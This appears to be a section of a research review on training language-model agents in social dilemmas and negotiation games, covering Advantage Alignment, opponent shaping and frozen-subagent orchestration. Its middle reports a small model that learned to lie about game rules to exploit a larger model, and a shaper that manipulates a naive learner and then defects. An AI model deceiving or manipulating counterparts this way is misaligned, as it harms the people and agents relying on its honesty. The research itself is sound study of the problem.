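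In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without sending messages. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players see all the values. Each player then states how many of each item it wants. If the two demands exceed the supply, the players share the items in proportion to their demands. Players who demand everything average 82.5 per round, while players who give each item to whoever values it more average 127.5.

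Trust-and-Split adds messages and private information. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors, and the players then divide ten coins. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Neither player knows who has the winning hand, so each sends one message before demanding a share of the coins. The hands and demands become public after the round, so a player can punish lies and greed in later rounds.

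If both players demand all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand demands nothing, the other gets 100, and the average is 50. So when the co-player demands all ten coins, a player with the losing hand who concedes them loses 5, and the co-player gains 50.

This dilemma is much milder than the prisoner's dilemma of the earlier sections. Ignoring discounting, conceding is worthwhile if it raises the co-player's chance of conceding once in return by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 50 in the earlier game.

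### Cooperative habits that training removed

Piche and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's reward started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the two negotiation games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while, then collapsed to it. The Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play.

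The theory of small games suggests why a cooperative start doesn't help. An agent benefits from cooperating only when others reciprocate, and a general habit of cooperating doesn't make agents reciprocate.

In a control experiment in Trust-and-Split, each agent's reward was the sum of both players' rewards, and the same algorithm reached 49.9 out of a possible 50. The models could therefore learn to cooperate with this algorithm, but not from their own rewards alone. The agents trained on summed rewards were easy to exploit. They earned 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

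### Exploiting a fixed model

In another experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose parameters stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, had a similar result after about 150 steps.

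Because the co-player was fixed, the learner faced a single-agent problem, which is the kind policy gradient handles best. The agents trained against each other had told the truth about their hands and then demanded everything. Lying probably gained them little, since their co-players also demanded everything. Both OpenAI models date from 2025 and ran with low reasoning effort, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models that reason for longer.

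### Advantage Alignment

LOLA needs second derivatives, which are too expensive for a language model. Advantage Alignment replaces them with a product of advantages. It assumes that a co-player is more likely to choose actions with higher action values, and tries to influence those values. For player 1, the advantage in round $t$ becomes

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k.$$

The first term is the ordinary advantage. In the second, $A^2_t$ measures how good the current actions are for player 2. The sum measures how well earlier rounds went for player 1, with more weight on recent ones, and $\beta$ scales the second term.

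The product works because player 2's return from an action includes the rewards of later rounds, and the result resembles tit-for-tat. Suppose player 2 did something in round $k$ that was good for player 1. If player 1 now benefits player 2, the earlier action becomes more valuable to player 2, who is then more likely to repeat it. If the earlier action was bad for player 1, the sum is negative, and the term favours actions that hurt player 2.

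For example, suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and +2 for player 2, and that player 1's advantage in the only earlier round was +2. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the total is

$$-1+0.5\times0.9\times2\times(0.9\times2)=0.62,$$

so player 1 learns to cooperate more. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −2.62, and player 1 learns to cooperate less.

The method is sensitive to the scale of the payoffs because the extra term multiplies two advantages. Dividing all rewards by 5 changes the 0.62 to −0.14. Piche and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each game and chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play. If $\beta$ is too large, agents can increase the extra term by doing badly, since the product of two negative advantages is positive.

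### What it changed

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with eight random seeds per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with players that always cooperated. They lost only the first round against a player that always defected. The table gives average rewards per round in the other two games, with the first player's reward first.

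| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

The agents gained most of the benefits of cooperation and lost little to greedy players, but they also took advantage of unconditional cooperators. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two negotiation games.

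A new agent was then trained with ordinary GRPO against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent and learned to cooperate, whereas training with GRPO against GPT-OSS-120B had led to exploitation. The learning rule was selfish in both cases, and the only difference was how the co-player responded to greed.

The agent also played half its games against an earlier version of itself, and agents in Split No-Comm became greedy without these older opponents. Learning in Trust-and-Split stalled at 27.0 when the group baseline was removed. Neither part of the training was enough alone, since every seed became greedy in all three games with $\beta=0$.

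Training was not fully reliable. In each negotiation game, two of the eight seeds ended at the greedy payoff. In the failed runs, the probabilities used to compute the updates no longer matched those used to generate the text, so the gradient estimates were wrong and the models' language deteriorated. When the researchers applied the Qwen settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps. Lee and colleagues also failed to reproduce Advantage Alignment in a small game, which is another reason for caution.

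The method also requires the co-player's advantages during training, but not afterwards. This is not a problem when one developer trains both agents, but competing companies would have to share their agents' rewards or estimate each other's.

### Shaping between language models

Advantage Alignment adds a shaping term to each update. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) instead has a language model learn to shape a co-player by observing how the co-player changes, as M-FOS and SHAPER do. The paper's method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory this requires into the prompt, which contains the last round's actions and how often each outcome has occurred.

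Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each answered with a single token. The naive learner updated its policy after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, using its total reward over all five, so its return included the effects of its behaviour on the naive learner's updates.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
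| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner ended up with less than the reward of 1 per round for mutual defection. The shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its co-player cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating. Starting with a more cooperative policy didn't help the naive learner, which ended with 0.01 per round when it initially cooperated about 75% of the time and 0.07 when it initially cooperated about 25% of the time.

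In the stag hunt, the same ability helped both players. Two naive learners settled on hare in nine of ten runs, but when one player was a shaper, every run reached stag. Shaping also led to cooperation in a modified prisoner's dilemma, but only because Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. They also found that giving a naive learner the extra information in its prompt didn't turn it into a shaper. They didn't test two shapers against each other, so the study leaves open whether selfish language models can shape each other into cooperation.

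### How far the evidence reaches

The language-model experiments involve two players, short games and small models. Piche and colleagues used games of exactly ten rounds. Players who know which round is last can safely defect in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. But the researchers found no difference when they made the length random, so the fixed length probably doesn't explain the greedy outcomes.

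Adapter training is another limitation, because updating all of a model's parameters might change its behavior faster or differently. The prisoner's dilemma experiments took about six hours per seed on one processor, and the Trust-and-Split experiments took about 48, which helps explain why the studies are small.

Advantage Alignment can handle more players by adding one extra term for each co-player. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, tested this version with small networks in a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk over 100 years. With the simulation's standard settings, there was hardly a dilemma. Even investors who cared almost only about companies' environmental scores barely changed the outcome. After the researchers made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective, Advantage Alignment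 produced more total wealth than independent PPO. Two of the researchers also worked on the language-model experiments, so this study is not independent support for the method.

### Training one agent at a time

Developers can avoid non-stationarity by training one agent and freezing the rest. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a model that learns to split a task among many subagents. Only the orchestrator, which assigns the work, learns during this training. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator's update treats their answers as observations from the environment.

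The team says it chose this design because training everything together is unstable and a shared outcome is weak evidence of who deserves credit. The final answer may be correct despite a subagent's mistake, or wrong even though most of the work was good. Earlier sections described these problems as non-stationarity and noisy team rewards.

Freezing the subagents doesn't remove poor local optima, and the orchestrator could still learn to do all the work itself. The researchers therefore added a reward for creating subagents. That reward alone would encourage the orchestrator to create subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so they also rewarded finished subtasks. Both extra rewards fade to zero during training. On broad search tasks, the trained system's score on one accuracy measure rose from 72.8% to 79.0%, and it was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

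It is unclear how common this design is in industry. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. According to the survey, public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code don't show whether reinforcement learning trains their agents to coordinate. Most research on training teams of language models assumes a common goal, which rules out social dilemmas.

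Researchers also use fixed co-players in games with conflicting interests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains a model against a fixed language model to protect the interests of the person it represents. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) sets trained agents against pretrained ones in games such as Avalon, where players hide their roles, and finds that the trained agents are particularly good at working out each player's role.

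A fixed co-player makes the learning problem stationary, but its behaviour affects whether the agent can learn to cooperate, as it can with a co-player that reciprocates, or learns to exploit a gullible one. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, try to control this by penalizing the agent for being exploitable, colluding or harming others. They trained two 2026 language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, against scripted strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Qwen model's average payoff per round rose from 1.64 to 2.38, and a measure of how much hostile strategies gained from it fell from 5.00 to 1.25. Part of that improvement came from an earlier stage in which the model imitated expert play.

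It is doubtful whether the penalties caused the rest. Arumugam and colleagues point out that a penalty shared by every game in a group disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. They say they avoid this by computing the exploitability penalty separately for each game. But their pseudocode computes all the penalties once per scripted opponent and subtracts the same total from every game in the group, so the penalties contribute nothing to the gradient.
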